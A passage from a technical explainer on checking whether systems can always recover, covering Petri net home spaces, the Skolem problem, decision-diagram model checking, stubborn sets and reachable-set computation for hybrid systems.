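| Leave | 1 Docked | 1 Out |
| Survey | 1 Out, 1 Packs | 1 Out |
| Return | 1 Out, 1 Packs | 1 Docked |
| Charge | 1 Docked | 1 Docked, 1 Packs |

At the start, both rovers are docked and the stock holds three packs. Docked rovers can charge any number of packs, so the net has infinitely many reachable configurations. R contains all configurations with no rover out.

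This fleet is not recoverable. If both rovers leave and then use all three packs on surveys, they are stranded because no transition can occur. This is the only trap state. If one rover is docked, the fleet can charge enough packs to bring the other home. If both are out with one pack left, a rover can return and start charging. If Leave required two docked rovers and sent out only one, the fleet would always be recoverable.

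Petri net researchers study this property under the name "home space". A set H is a home space for a set X of starting configurations if every configuration reachable from X can reach H. This is AG EF R with H as the recovery set R. Jančar and Leroux (2024), in *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and Its Ackermannian Complexity*, give the example of checking whether a system can always be reset.

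Jančar and Leroux proved that the home-space problem is decidable for all semilinear X and H. A linear set consists of a base configuration and everything one can get from it by repeatedly adding configurations from a finite list, called the periods. A semilinear set is a finite union of linear sets. The set "no rover out" is linear, because it consists of all configurations made by adding docked rovers and packs to an empty net. In 1989, David de Frutos Escrig and Colette Johnen had already proved the problem decidable when there is one starting configuration and H is a finite union of linear sets with the same periods, as is the case for the fleet.

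The general result is close to the limit of what an algorithm can decide. Reachability requires only that the reachable configurations overlap the recovery region, while recoverability requires that they all lie inside it. Checking whether they all lie inside is undecidable if the reachable configurations come from one Petri net and the recovery region from another. Recoverability is also undecidable if H may be the set of configurations that another Petri net can reach. The proof of Jančar and Leroux depends on using the same net for the way out and the way back.

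### Reducing recoverability to reachability

The main idea of the proof is a non-reachability core, a set C with two properties:

- No configuration in C can reach H.
- Every configuration that cannot reach H can reach C.

H is then a home space exactly when the starting configurations cannot reach C. In a finite graph, the states that cannot reach H contain groups that no path leaves and in which every state can reach every other. One state from each group is enough for a core. For the fleet, C contains the configurations with at least one rover out, no rover docked and no packs. Checking recoverability therefore takes a single reachability check, of whether the fleet can reach C.

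To construct a core when H is a single configuration b, Jančar and Leroux use the total number of tokens. This total cannot fall forever, so every configuration can reach one from which the total can fall no further. If such a configuration has more tokens than b, it cannot reach b. Only finitely many configurations have no more tokens than b, and an algorithm can check whether each of these can reach b with the known procedure for Petri net reachability. The core consists of the configurations that can reach neither a lower total nor b.

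The algorithm also needs a finite description of this infinite set. Petri nets provide one because extra tokens never block a transition. If the total can be lowered from one configuration, it can also be lowered from every configuration with at least as many tokens in each place, so a finite list of minimal configurations describes the whole set. The counter machine in the previous section lacks this property because it can test whether a counter is 0. Jančar and Leroux extend the construction to linear sets, and they handle a union by checking whether one run can pass through a core for each part in turn.

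### What Ackermannian growth means

The home-space problem is decidable but, in the worst case, extraordinarily expensive. Jančar and Leroux proved that it is Ackermann-complete. They define a sequence of functions that starts with F<sub>0</sub>(n) = n + 1. Each later function applies the one before it n + 1 times, starting from n:

> F<sub>1</sub>(n) = 2n + 1
>
> F<sub>2</sub>(n) = (n + 1) · 2<sup>n+1</sup> − 1

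This version of the Ackermann function maps n to F<sub>n</sub>(n). Its value is 3 for n = 1, 23 for n = 2, and more than 2^(2^(2^70)) for n = 3. Just writing down how many digits that last value has would take more than 10<sup>20</sup> digits. The time an algorithm needs for the hardest nets grows roughly like this function.

Reachability for Petri nets is Ackermann-complete too, so the extra quantifier does not make the problem harder on this scale. To show that recoverability is at least as hard as reachability, Jančar and Leroux take a net and a target configuration y and add two exits to the net. The first exit is always open and leads to a mode in which the net can discard all its tokens and recover. The second removes exactly the tokens of y and leads to a mode from which the net can recover only if at least one token is left over. If the net can reach y exactly, it can take the second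 exit with no tokens left over and then cannot recover. If it cannot reach y, it can always recover.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For the improved fleet, the proof is the invariant "at least one rover is docked" and the recipe "Charge some number of times, then Return some number of times". If k rovers are out, repeating each transition k times brings them all home. For the original fleet, the proof of failure is the path to the stranded configuration and a set of configurations that includes the stranded one, does not overlap H and has no transition leading out. Jančar and Leroux show that every semilinear home-space problem has a proof of one of these two kinds. A verifier can search for both at once and will always finish, although the proof may be enormous.

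Some proofs need only simple arithmetic. Memmi studies semiflows, which are weighted sums of token counts that no transition changes. In the fleet, for example, the number of docked rovers plus the number out is always 2. Memmi combines semiflows with home spaces to analyse nets with parameters, so one argument can cover many sizes of a system.

### Timed automata

The extra quantifier also leaves the complexity class unchanged for timed automata. Rajeev Alur, Costas Courcoubetis and David Dill proved in 1993 that checking branching-time formulas on these automata is PSPACE-complete, as is checking reachability. Their logic adds time limits to the operators of computation tree logic, and the recoverability formula AG EF R is one of its simpler formulas.

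Suppose the rover drives only between fixed sites with known travel times, and its battery lasts 20 seconds. A timed automaton can describe this rover with one clock for the time since the last charge and another for the time spent on the current leg. At a site 8 seconds from the nearest charger, the rover is in a trap state if more than 12 seconds have passed since it last charged.

A verifier divides the states of a timed automaton into finitely many regions, as the previous section described. Two states in the same region can make matching moves into the same later regions, although the exact delays may differ. If R is a union of regions, either all states in a region can reach R or none can. The verifier can therefore check AG EF R on the finite graph of regions.

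As with reachability, the verifier can check recoverability without storing the whole graph. For each region, it can check whether the start can reach that region and whether the region can reach R. Each check needs only polynomial memory, which the verifier can reuse for the next. Checking recoverability therefore takes longer than checking reachability but needs little more memory.

### A three-line loop that nobody can decide

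Deterministic linear systems appear simpler than any of these models. Each step computes new values by adding fixed multiples of the old ones, and the system never makes a choice. Yet no one knows an algorithm that decides reachability for all of them. The following loop updates all its variables at once, using exact whole numbers:

```
a, b, c, d, n = 1, 0, 1, 0, 0
while 4a + 8c + n ≠ 0:
    a, b, c, d, n = −4a − 7b, 7a − 4b, 8c − d, c + 8d, n + 1
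```

The first four values of the expression in the second line are 12, 49, 374 and 6003. The loop stops if the expression ever equals 0. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, July 2026) presents the sequence in a different form, as a case where nobody yet knew whether 0 ever appears. The survey reports that a computer can prove in less than a minute that none of the first 10<sup>1000</sup> values is 0.

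The values form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed linear combination of the d terms before it. The smallest such d is the order, which is 6 for this loop and 2 for the Fibonacci numbers. The Skolem problem asks whether a sequence contains 0. According to *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026), this question is equivalent to asking whether a linear loop over the integers with a linear test terminates. The Positivity problem asks whether every term is at least 0. A designer might ask this to check that a safety margin never becomes negative.

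The Positivity problem is at least as hard as the Skolem problem. If u<sub>n</sub> is a linear recurrence sequence of integers, then so is u<sub>n</sub>² − 1, and all its terms are at least 0 exactly when u<sub>n</sub> never equals 0.

The usual method is to write the nth term as a sum of nth powers of fixed complex numbers, called characteristic roots, with coefficients that may depend on n. If one root has a larger absolute value than the others, its power eventually outweighs the rest, so no term can be 0 after some computable point, and a computer can check the terms before it. Alan Baker's theorem on logarithms extends this argument to two or three largest roots of equal absolute value by limiting how closely their contributions can cancel. The loop has four largest roots, −4 ± 7i and 8 ± i, all with absolute value √65, so the argument doesn't cover it. Another method is to look for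 a whole number m that divides no term, which would prove that no term is 0 because every m divides 0. Bacik and colleagues show that this also fails for the loop, because every m divides some term.

The survey reports the following results. A sequence is simple if its characteristic polynomial has no repeated root.

| Question | Cases with a known algorithm |
|---|---|
| Is some term 0? (Skolem) | Order up to 4 |
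| Are all terms at least 0? (Positivity) | Order up to 5; simple sequences up to order 9 |
| Are all terms at least 0 from some point on? (Ultimate Positivity) | Order up to 5; all simple sequences |
| Are infinitely many terms 0? | All sequences |

Most of the progress on Skolem dates from the 1980s. *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) settled the last case at order 4, which involves complex algebraic numbers. Skolem is NP-hard for general sequences. An algorithm for Positivity at order 6 would let mathematicians compute how closely fractions can approximate each number in a certain family of transcendental numbers, which they cannot currently do for any number in the family.

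Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural decidability of the Skolem Problem*, proved that Skolem is decidable if a strengthened version of Cramér's conjecture on gaps between primes is true. In that case, any zero occurs before a double-exponential bound that depends on the size of the sequence's description. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) calls the resulting algorithm impractical.

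The many mathematical results that AI produced in autumn 2026 do not appear to include a solution to the Skolem problem. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) and *Higher Kloosterman sums in finite semi-simple algebras* (2026), both from November, still describe its decidability as open. Positivity therefore has no known general algorithm either, because such an algorithm would also solve Skolem.

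Recoverability is easier to check than reachability for these systems, whereas the reverse is true for general programs. Suppose the loop keeps running after it reaches 0, and let R be the set of states where the tested expression is 0. The system has only one path, so AG EF R means that it visits R infinitely often. By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the positions of the zeros in any linear recurrence sequence form a finite set together with finitely many arithmetic progressions. So if the sequence has infinitely many zeros, it is 0 at every position in some arithmetic progression. An algorithm can check for this by splitting the sequence into suitable regularly spaced parts and testing finitely many terms of each. In the three-line loop, no part is 0 throughout, so recoverability fails, although no one knows whether the system ever reaches R.

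An engineer is more likely to choose a recovery set R with some width, such as all states where a linear expression is at least 0. Recoverability then fails exactly when the expression is negative from some point on. This is a form of Ultimate Positivity, which an algorithm can decide for all simple sequences. The known proof does not show when the expression becomes negative for good, so a verifier can establish that the system eventually stops returning to R, but not when.

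## State explosion and symbolic model checking of "always recoverable"

If a model has finitely many states, recoverability is decidable, because the backward search for the recovery region and the forward search for reachable states must both end. But these searches can take too long to be practical. The rover on a grid of 21 positions and 21 charge levels has 441 states. Two such rovers have 441², or 194,481, joint states, and ten have 441<sup>10</sup>, about 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. At a billion states per second, a computer would need about nine billion years to visit each of these once, and storing one bit per state would take 35 trillion terabytes.

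This growth is called state explosion. Each new component multiplies the number of states but adds only a few lines to the model's description, so the graph is exponentially larger than the description. The exact check still takes time proportional to the size of the graph. If the ten rovers never affect each other, a verifier needs to check only one. But if they share a charger, whether one rover can get home may depend on where the other nine are, so the verifier has to consider combinations of positions.

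### PSPACE-completeness

For models given as a list of interacting components, or as a program with bounded variables, checking AG EF R is PSPACE-complete.

A polynomial amount of memory is enough because a verifier can test reachability without storing the graph. To test whether state s can reach state t within 2<sup>k</sup> steps, it tries every state m as a midpoint and checks whether s can reach m, and m can reach t, within 2<sup>k−1</sup> steps each. It answers these shorter questions the same way, so it stores only a few states for each level of halving. One grid rover takes 10 bits, five for x and five for b. Ten rovers take 100 bits and need at most 100 levels, so the test fits in a few kilobytes. The verifier can then check the states one at a time, as it does with the regions of a timed automaton. This takes far longer than the ordinary search, so the method is only of theoretical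 interest.

The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. Any computation that uses polynomial memory and ends in "yes" or "no" can be written as a model with one component per memory cell, whose transitions carry out the steps of the computation. R is the state in which the answer is "yes", and the model stays there once it reaches it. The model has only one path, so AG EF R holds exactly when the answer is "yes". The same construction shows that reachability is PSPACE-hard, so here, as with timed automata, the extra quantifier does not raise the complexity class.

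### Sets of states as formulas

These results concern the worst case. Many enormous sets of states have short descriptions. For example, the condition b ≥ x is equally short for 441 states and for 441 million. Symbolic model checking uses this by working on formulas that stand for whole sets of states. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2005) describes the method as calculating fixed points over these sets.

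The classic data structure for such formulas is the binary decision diagram. It tests the bits of a state one at a time, in a fixed order, and ends in "true" if the state belongs to the set and "false" if it does not. As an example, let x and b be numbers from 0 to 3, with high bits x₁ and b₁ and low bits x₀ and b₀. This diagram represents b ≥ x:

| Node | Bit tested | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
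| 1 | x₁ | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | b₁ | node 4 | true |
| 3 | b₁ | false | node 4 |
| 4 | x₀ | true | node 5 |
| 5 | b₀ | false | true |

For x = 2 and b = 3, whose bits are 10 and 11, the path goes from node 1 to node 3 to node 4 and ends in "true". If the high bits are equal, only the low bits matter, so nodes 2 and 3 can both lead to node 4, which keeps the diagram small. A reduced diagram merges all identical parts in this way and leaves out tests that don't affect the result. For a given order of the bits, every set has exactly one reduced diagram, so a program can tell at once whether two sets are equal.

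With n bits per number, the diagram for b ≥ x has 3n − 1 nodes. For the grid rover, n is 5, and adding the condition b ≤ 20 gives a diagram with 26 nodes for the 231 states of the recovery region. For ten independent rovers, the program can connect the "true" exit of each rover's diagram to the first node of the next. The combined diagram has 260 nodes and represents about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> states.

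A second diagram represents the transitions. It reads the bits of two states, s and s′, and ends in "true" if the model can step from s to s′. Two operations combine it with a set S:

- The image of S contains all states that some state in S can step to.
- The pre-image of S, written Pre(S), contains all states that can step to some state in S.

To compute Pre(S), the program takes the formula "s can step to s′, and s′ is in S" and removes the bits of s′ one at a time. To remove a bit, it sets the bit to 0 in one copy of the formula and to 1 in another, then joins the copies with "or".

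### Two fixed points

The formula AG EF R is a fixed point inside another fixed point:

EF R is the smallest set Y with Y = R ∪ Pre(Y), and AG Y is the largest set Z with Z = Y ∩ {states whose successors all lie in Z}.

The program computes Y by starting from R and adding pre-images until nothing changes. It then sets Z = Y and removes from Z every state that has a successor outside Z, again until nothing changes. The model satisfies AG EF R if the start state is still in Z.

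The table shows both calculations for the free rover. On the grid, every move or wait uses one unit of charge, and a rover at the charger with b = 0 can only refill.

| Round | Y | States in Y | Z | States in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 0 | 21 | b ≥ x | 231 |
| 1 | x ≤ 1 and b ≥ x | 41 | b ≥ x + 2, or x = b = 0 | 191 |
| 2 | x ≤ 2 and b ≥ x | 60 | b ≥ x + 4, or x = b = 0 | 154 |
| 3 | x ≤ 3 and b ≥ x | 78 | b ≥ x + 6, or x = b = 0 | 121 |
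| 10 | x ≤ 10 and b ≥ x | 176 | b ≥ x + 20, or x = b = 0 | 2 |

Y reaches its final 231 states in round 20. Driving outwards lowers b by 1 and raises x by 1, so each round removes from Z the states whose margin is up to two units larger than before. Round 11 removes the start state, which has a full rover at the charger. Round 12 removes the state with an empty rover at the charger, whose only move leads to the start state, leaving Z empty. The free rover therefore has no state from which it is certain to stay recoverable. For the careful rover, no transition leaves Y, so the first round removes nothing and the property holds.

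A program can also replace the second calculation with a forward one. It computes images from the start state and stops if one of them contains a state outside Y. For the free rover this happens in round 11, at x = 11 and b = 9.

The number of rounds depends on the length of paths, not on the number of states. If ten independent rovers all move every second and R means that all are at the charger, the backward search still takes 20 rounds, and every set it computes is a chain of ten small diagrams. A search that lists states could not finish. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues used decision diagrams to check a simple pipelined circuit with more than 10<sup>20</sup> states, when verifiers that listed states could handle a few million at most.

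### When the diagrams blow up

The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. The small diagrams above alternate between x and b. If the diagram instead tests all the bits of x before any bit of b, it needs a separate branch for every value of x, because each value leads to a different condition on b. The number of nodes is then 3 · 2<sup>n</sup> − n − 3:

| Bits per number | Alternating x and b | All of x first |
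|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 88 |
| 20 | 59 | 3,145,705 |

Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools rely on rules of thumb. *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest*, by Amat, Amparore and colleagues, analyses six years of results from an annual competition between verification tools and calls these rules "critical to efficiency". It attributes much of one tool's progress between 2018 and 2019 to a better ordering method. Another tool, tedd, runs ordinary state-by-state searches alongside its diagrams, partly in case it finds no good order.

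For some sets, no variable order keeps the diagram small. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n under any order. A world model that multiplies variables, for example to calculate energy use from load and distance, can run into this problem.

Another weakness of backward search for EF R is that it computes every state that could reach R, including states the system never enters. Suppose a fleet has 20 rovers and 20 docks, and R means that every rover is in a dock of its own. If each rover always returns to the dock with its own number, only one arrangement in R is reachable, but the diagram for R still has to cover all 20! arrangements. Once the positions of the first ten rovers are fixed, the diagram needs a different node for each set of ten docks they may occupy, and there are 184,756 such sets. Changing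 the order of the rovers in the diagram doesn't help. A program can avoid the problem here by computing the reachable states first and ignoring all others in the backward search, but this only works if the reachable states have a small diagram.

### Why faster methods for invariants do not carry over

An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state, such as "the rover is never in the crater". Verifiers can check invariants with methods based on SAT solvers, which search for values that make a Boolean formula true. These methods often scale much better than decision diagrams.

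One of these methods is IC3, also called property-directed reachability or PDR. It uses the solver to find a state one step away from a bad state, tries to prove that the system cannot reach that state within a given number of steps, and generalises each proof to exclude many similar states. It succeeds when the states not yet excluded form an inductive invariant. Interpolation also finds an inductive invariant, but it starts from the solver's proof that no bad state lies within k steps. From that proof it extracts a formula that covers all states reachable in one step and excludes any state that can reach a bad state in the remaining k − 1 steps.

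Both methods need a formula for the bad states at the outset. For AG EF R, these are the trap states, from which no path reaches R. A SAT solver only checks whether some value satisfies a formula, so it can't directly search for a state defined by a condition on *all* paths from it. If a verifier already has a formula for the recovery region, it can use IC3 to check that the system always stays in that region, which is an ordinary invariant, but computing the region is usually the hard part.

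A well-known trick turns some other properties into invariants. To check that every run eventually reaches R, a verifier can add a second copy of all the variables to the model. At some point the model saves its current state in the copy, and the verifier checks whether a run can return to that state without ever having visited R. In a finite model, the property fails exactly when such a run exists. The trick works because one such run is enough to refute the property.

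A loop outside R does not disprove recoverability, as the parked rover example in the first section showed. No condition on single runs is equivalent to AG EF R, so choosing a different run would not make the method work.

The tools' own reports to the Model Checking Contest (2025) are consistent with this. The only tool whose report listed PDR used it for reachability questions and did not enter the category for computation tree logic (CTL), to which AG EF R belongs. The report for TAPAAL, which won that category, listed state-by-state search among its techniques, and the report for the runner-up, ITS-Tools, listed decision diagrams.

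### Shrinking the model without changing the answer

A verifier can also shrink the model before checking it. Removing behaviour can create or destroy recoverability, so the verifier needs a proof that the particular reduction does neither.

The safest reduction merges bisimilar states. Two states are bisimilar if both or neither belong to R, and if every step from one can be matched by a step from the other to a bisimilar state. Repeating this match gives every path to R from one state a matching path from the other, and merging the two states preserves the truth of every CTL formula. Suppose the rover's model includes an odometer with 1,000 possible readings that affects nothing else. The model has 441,000 states, but states that differ only in the odometer reading are bisimilar, and merging them leaves 441.

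Symmetry is a common source of bisimilar states. If ten rovers are identical and R does not depend on which rover is which, swapping two of them produces a bisimilar state, so the verifier only has to track how many rovers are in each of the 441 states. This cuts the total number of states by a factor of more than three million, from 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> to about 8.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which is still far too many to list. The reduction is smaller if R depends on a particular rover, for instance by requiring that the one with the samples gets home.

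### Stubborn sets

Another reduction avoids searching every order of events that do not affect each other. If ten rovers each make one independent move, a full search visits 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states, one for each set of rovers that have already moved. Every order ends in the same state, and following just one order visits 11 states.

In each state, the stubborn set method chooses a set of transitions and follows only those in the set that can occur. *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (2020) explains that the sets were called stubborn because the original ones contained an action that the outside world could not disable, so they seemed determined to act whatever happened around them.

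*Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (Valmari, 2015) gives three conditions for the basic version of the method, where t is any transition in the stubborn set of the current state.

- **D0.** If any transition can occur in the current state, the set contains one that can.
- **D1.** If t can occur after a sequence of transitions from outside the set, it can also occur before them, and the final state is the same.
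- **D2.** If t can occur now, no sequence of transitions from outside the set can disable it.

These conditions do not preserve every property, because the search may keep following one part of the system and never explore another. Valmari proved that they do preserve one form of recoverability, in which the system can reach a terminal state, where no transition can occur, from every reachable state. This is AG EF R, where R is the set of terminal states.

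The first half of the proof shows that if a terminal state is reachable from a state s of the reduced graph, the reduced search can still reach it from s. Some transition on the path from s to the terminal state in the full graph must belong to the stubborn set of s. Otherwise, by D0 and D2, a member of the set could still occur at the end of the path, and the end would not be terminal. By D1, the first such transition can be moved to the front of the path. The reduced search follows this transition, and the remaining path is one step shorter. Repeating the argument gives a path to the same terminal state within the reduced graph.

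The second half shows that the reduced search cannot miss every trap. If the full model has no terminal state at all, D0 ensures that the reduced graph has none either. Otherwise, if a trap is reachable, some path contains a fatal step, which leads from a state that can still terminate to one that cannot. The reduced search can follow a rearranged version of this path. Each of its steps does one of three things:

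- It brings the fatal step closer.
- It uses up part of the alternative path to a terminal state, while a fatal step remains available.
- It takes the fatal step early. The new state is then either a trap itself or has another fatal step nearer than the old one.

This cannot continue forever, so the reduced search eventually enters a trap.

An engineer usually wants to check a different R, but can often adapt the model. Valmari shows that if the system can always reach a terminal state, it can always reach R exactly when every terminal state is in R. The engineer can therefore let the system shut down permanently whenever it is in R. The verifier then checks that a terminal state is always reachable and that every terminal state is in R.

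Letting components stop one at a time is a stronger test, as Valmari's main example shows. It models Peterson's algorithm, which lets several programs take turns using something that only one may use at a time. The verifier checked that program 0 could still get its turn from every reachable state, and the first model passed. Valmari then allowed each program to stop requesting turns, and the verifier found that, even with only two programs, program 0 could get trapped waiting forever if program 1 stopped. The cause was an indexing mistake in the model, where the value 0 meant both "not trying" and "at the first gate". The first model still passed because another program always eventually requested a turn and let the waiting one through, and EF counts a way back even if it depends on such help.

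Valmari measured the savings on the corrected model, using a laptop with 2 GB of memory:

| Programs | States, full search | States, stubborn sets | Time, full search | Time, stubborn sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 574 | 378 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 96,854 | 44,868 | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 26,209,918 | 9,318,636 | 184 s | 62.7 s |

The reduction removes almost two thirds of the states for four programs, but the reduced graph still grows about 200-fold from three programs to four. It removes more states when components interact less. In a variant of the model that could deadlock and had interchangeable programs, stubborn sets and symmetry together cut the number of states to roughly the square of the number of programs.

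### What current tools can check

The best public evidence on how model checkers scale comes from the Model Checking Contest, which tests tools on Petri nets from fields such as hardware, network protocols, biology and business processes. Under the rules of the Model Checking Contest (2026), a tool has one hour and 16 GB of memory, on one or four processor cores, to answer a set of 16 CTL formulas about a net. Each net has two such sets.

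Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, report on 147 models in 1,953 sizes and variants, which makes 62,496 formulas in each of the three categories below. One of the new models that year had up to 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions. TAPAAL gave the most correct answers in every category:

| Category | Answered by TAPAAL | Share | Answered by no other tool |
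|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 60,138 | 96.2% | 916 |
| Conditions on single runs | 58,135 | 93.0% | 2,755 |
| CTL | 46,079 | 73.7% | 13,900 |

About 30% of TAPAAL's CTL answers therefore have no second tool to confirm them, but TAPAAL made no mistakes on the 32,137 CTL answers the organisers could use to compare tools.

CTL has been the harder category for years. In 2023, according to Amat and colleagues, the best tool answered 75.4% of the CTL formulas, and all tools together answered 86.5%. GreatSPN, which relies on decision diagrams, answered about 41%, but roughly a tenth of those were formulas that no other tool answered. TAPAAL did better by simplifying the net and the formula, then exploring states only as far as the formula required.

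These shares are only a rough guide to recoverability. The organisers generate the formulas at random and try to discard those that a simple search of 2,000 states can settle, so many are more complicated than AG EF R. The contest's liveness question is closer to recoverability, because a Petri net is live if every transition can always become possible again, which means that AG EF "t can occur" holds for each transition t. In 2023 the tools together answered this question for 95.5% of the nets, with only half an hour for each. But 17% of the models were known to be live, and 63% could deadlock. A single deadlock proves that a net is not live, so most of these answers did not require a proof that a way back always remains.

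## Over-approximation and abstraction refinement

A hybrid model has infinitely many states, and a verifier usually cannot describe the reachable ones exactly. Instead, it can compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If this set contains no bad state, the system never enters one. If it contains a bad state, that state may be unreachable, and the verifier needs a tighter set before it can conclude anything.

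### One flowpipe, step by step

A flowpipe is a chain of sets that together enclose every state a system passes through over time. Suppose the rover leaves the charger with between 19 and 20 units of charge, drives out at full speed, and turns back as soon as b = x + 2. On the way home x and b both fall by 1 per second, so the rover always arrives with exactly 2 units. A tool that stores sets as boxes, with one interval per variable, would proceed as follows.

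1. **Split time.** The tool divides the trip into segments of one second.
2. **Enclose each segment.** After t seconds x is t and b lies between 19 − t and 20 − t. The box for the ninth second is therefore x from 8 to 9 and b from 10 to 12.
3. **Intersect with the guard.** The first eight boxes miss the line b = x + 2. The ninth box meets it between the points (8, 10) and (9, 11), and the smallest box around this piece of line has x from 8 to 9 and b from 10 to 11. The tenth box only touches the line at (9, 11).
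4. **Apply the jump.** The rover switches from Out to Back. This jump resets nothing, so the box carries over.
5. **Continue in the new mode.** The tool moves the box towards the charger, again in one-second segments. Three successive boxes meet x = 0, with charges of 2 to 4, 1 to 3, and 0 to 2.

The jump to Docked then sets b to 20. That state is in the initial set, so the same boxes cover every later trip. The tool has therefore proved that this rover always gets home.

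The proof only just succeeds, because the computed charge on arrival ranges from 0 to 4, although the real value is 2. Half-second segments would narrow the range to between 1 and 3. If the rover turned at b = x + 1 instead, it would still get home with 1 unit left, but the one-second boxes would include the state x = 1, b = 0, causing a false alarm.

### The wrapping error

An enclosing box also grows when the system rotates the set inside it. For example, a mass on a spring has position p and velocity v, and in suitable units the point (p, v) moves around a circle. Initially both p and v lie between −1 and 1. Each step turns the set by 45 degrees, and the tool then encloses the result in a new box.

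| Step | True range of p and v | Computed range | Area of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1.41 to 1.41 (a square on its corner) | −1.41 to 1.41 | 8 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 16 |

In the first step, the box adds four empty corners to the tilted square. The second step rotates these corners as if they contained real states, and encloses them in a larger box. After a full turn, the box is 16 times too wide. Shorter steps increase the error because the tool wraps the set more often. With steps of one degree, the box is about 480 times too wide after one turn.

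A zonotope avoids this error. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and contains all points

> c + α₁g₁ + … + α<sub>m</sub>g<sub>m</sub>, with each α between −1 and 1.

The initial square has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tool rotates the square by rotating its two generators, which gives the exact set after every step. Zonotopes also help with the rover, where the piece of guard line in step 3 is a zonotope with centre (8.5, 10.5) and the single generator (0.5, 0.5). This zonotope preserves the relation between x and b that the box lost, so the computed charge on arrival is exactly 2.

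For a nonlinear system, a tool can replace the dynamics with a linear approximation over each short time step and add a bound on the error. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, give the basic step as

> R<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>Aτ</sup>R<sub>k−1</sub> ⊕ L ⊕ τW.

Here τ is the length of the step, A describes the linear approximation, L encloses its error, and W contains the possible disturbances. The symbol ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. This is easy for zonotopes, because the tool only has to add the centres and join the lists of generators. But the lists get longer with every step, so tools cap the order, which is the number of generators per dimension, and enclose the surplus generators in a box, which brings back some wrapping error.

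### Taylor models

Zonotopes are convex, so they fit poorly when nonlinear dynamics bend a set into a curved shape. A Taylor model represents the curved shape with a polynomial in time and the initial values, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

The tool JuliaReach first computes a polynomial without any guarantee and then validates it. Suppose the rover coasts with its motor off, its speed v starts at 1, and drag slows it according to v̇ = −v². For the first 0.1 seconds, take the polynomial 1 − t and guess that the error is at most r. The tool puts this guess into the equation

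> v(t) = 1 − ∫₀ᵗ v(s)² ds.

If the result always lies within the guessed bounds, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. Here the new error is at most 0.00967 + 0.19r + 0.1r². A guess of r = 0.01 fails because the new error could be 0.0116. With r = 0.012 it is at most 0.01197, so the guess is valid, and the speed after 0.1 seconds lies between 0.888 and 0.912. The true value is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. When a guess fails, JuliaReach enlarges the error interval or shortens the time step (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026). Their *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* covers the nonlinear part of an annual friendly competition between verification tools.

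Another approach encloses the reachable states in a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, and optimises how the shape changes over time. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, prove that the enclosure is valid however the shape changes, because its size adjusts to compensate. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for changes that make the final set smaller, and a user can stop it at any time and still have a valid enclosure.

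### Why guards and long horizons cause trouble

Different parts of a set usually reach a guard at different times. The tool has to either enclose all the crossing pieces in one set, which adds states the system can't reach, or follow each piece separately, which multiplies the computation. The intersection of a zonotope with a guard is generally not a zonotope, so the tool also has to enclose each piece in a new zonotope.

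The competition includes two models that are difficult for this reason. In one, a spacecraft approaching a space station may abort at any moment between minutes 120 and 150. The tool Ariadne could not finish this benchmark because it followed a huge number of separate trajectories and could not recombine them. In the other, a predator–prey model almost touches a circular guard. Some runs from the initial set enter and leave the circle once and others do so twice, so a tool has to track different sequences of jumps. Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach all did this in 1.6 to 81 seconds.

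Long horizons are difficult because the error at each step increases the error at the next. If a tool linearises v̇ = −v² around the centre of an interval of radius r, the error in v̇ can be as large as r². Doubling the interval's width quadruples this error, which widens the next interval further. In some systems nearby states converge, which counteracts this growth, but in others they diverge.

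Tools can split the initial set into smaller pieces, but halving it in each of n dimensions produces 2<sup>n</sup> pieces. For a pair of coupled oscillators in the competition, CORA needed 13 pieces and two artificial guards, placed across the flow to shrink the set. Geretti and colleagues report that the computed set would have exploded in size without these guards.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope can store several separate pieces as one object because some of its factors are binary, meaning they can only be −1 or 1. For example, 5.5 + 3β + 0.5α, with β binary and α between −1 and 1, describes a rover that is either between 2 and 3 or between 8 and 9 units from the charger. With n binary factors, one object can represent up to 2<sup>n</sup> pieces. Linear equations between the factors can remove parts of a piece, but what remains is still convex.

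*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) also allows products and powers of the continuous factors, so the pieces can be curved. The paper gives exact formulas for cutting such a set at a flat guard and for joining two sets. At each time step, its algorithm cuts the current set along the guards, moves each part according to its own mode, and joins the results. This avoids the error that comes from enclosing several pieces in one convex set, although moving a part may still require an over-approximation.

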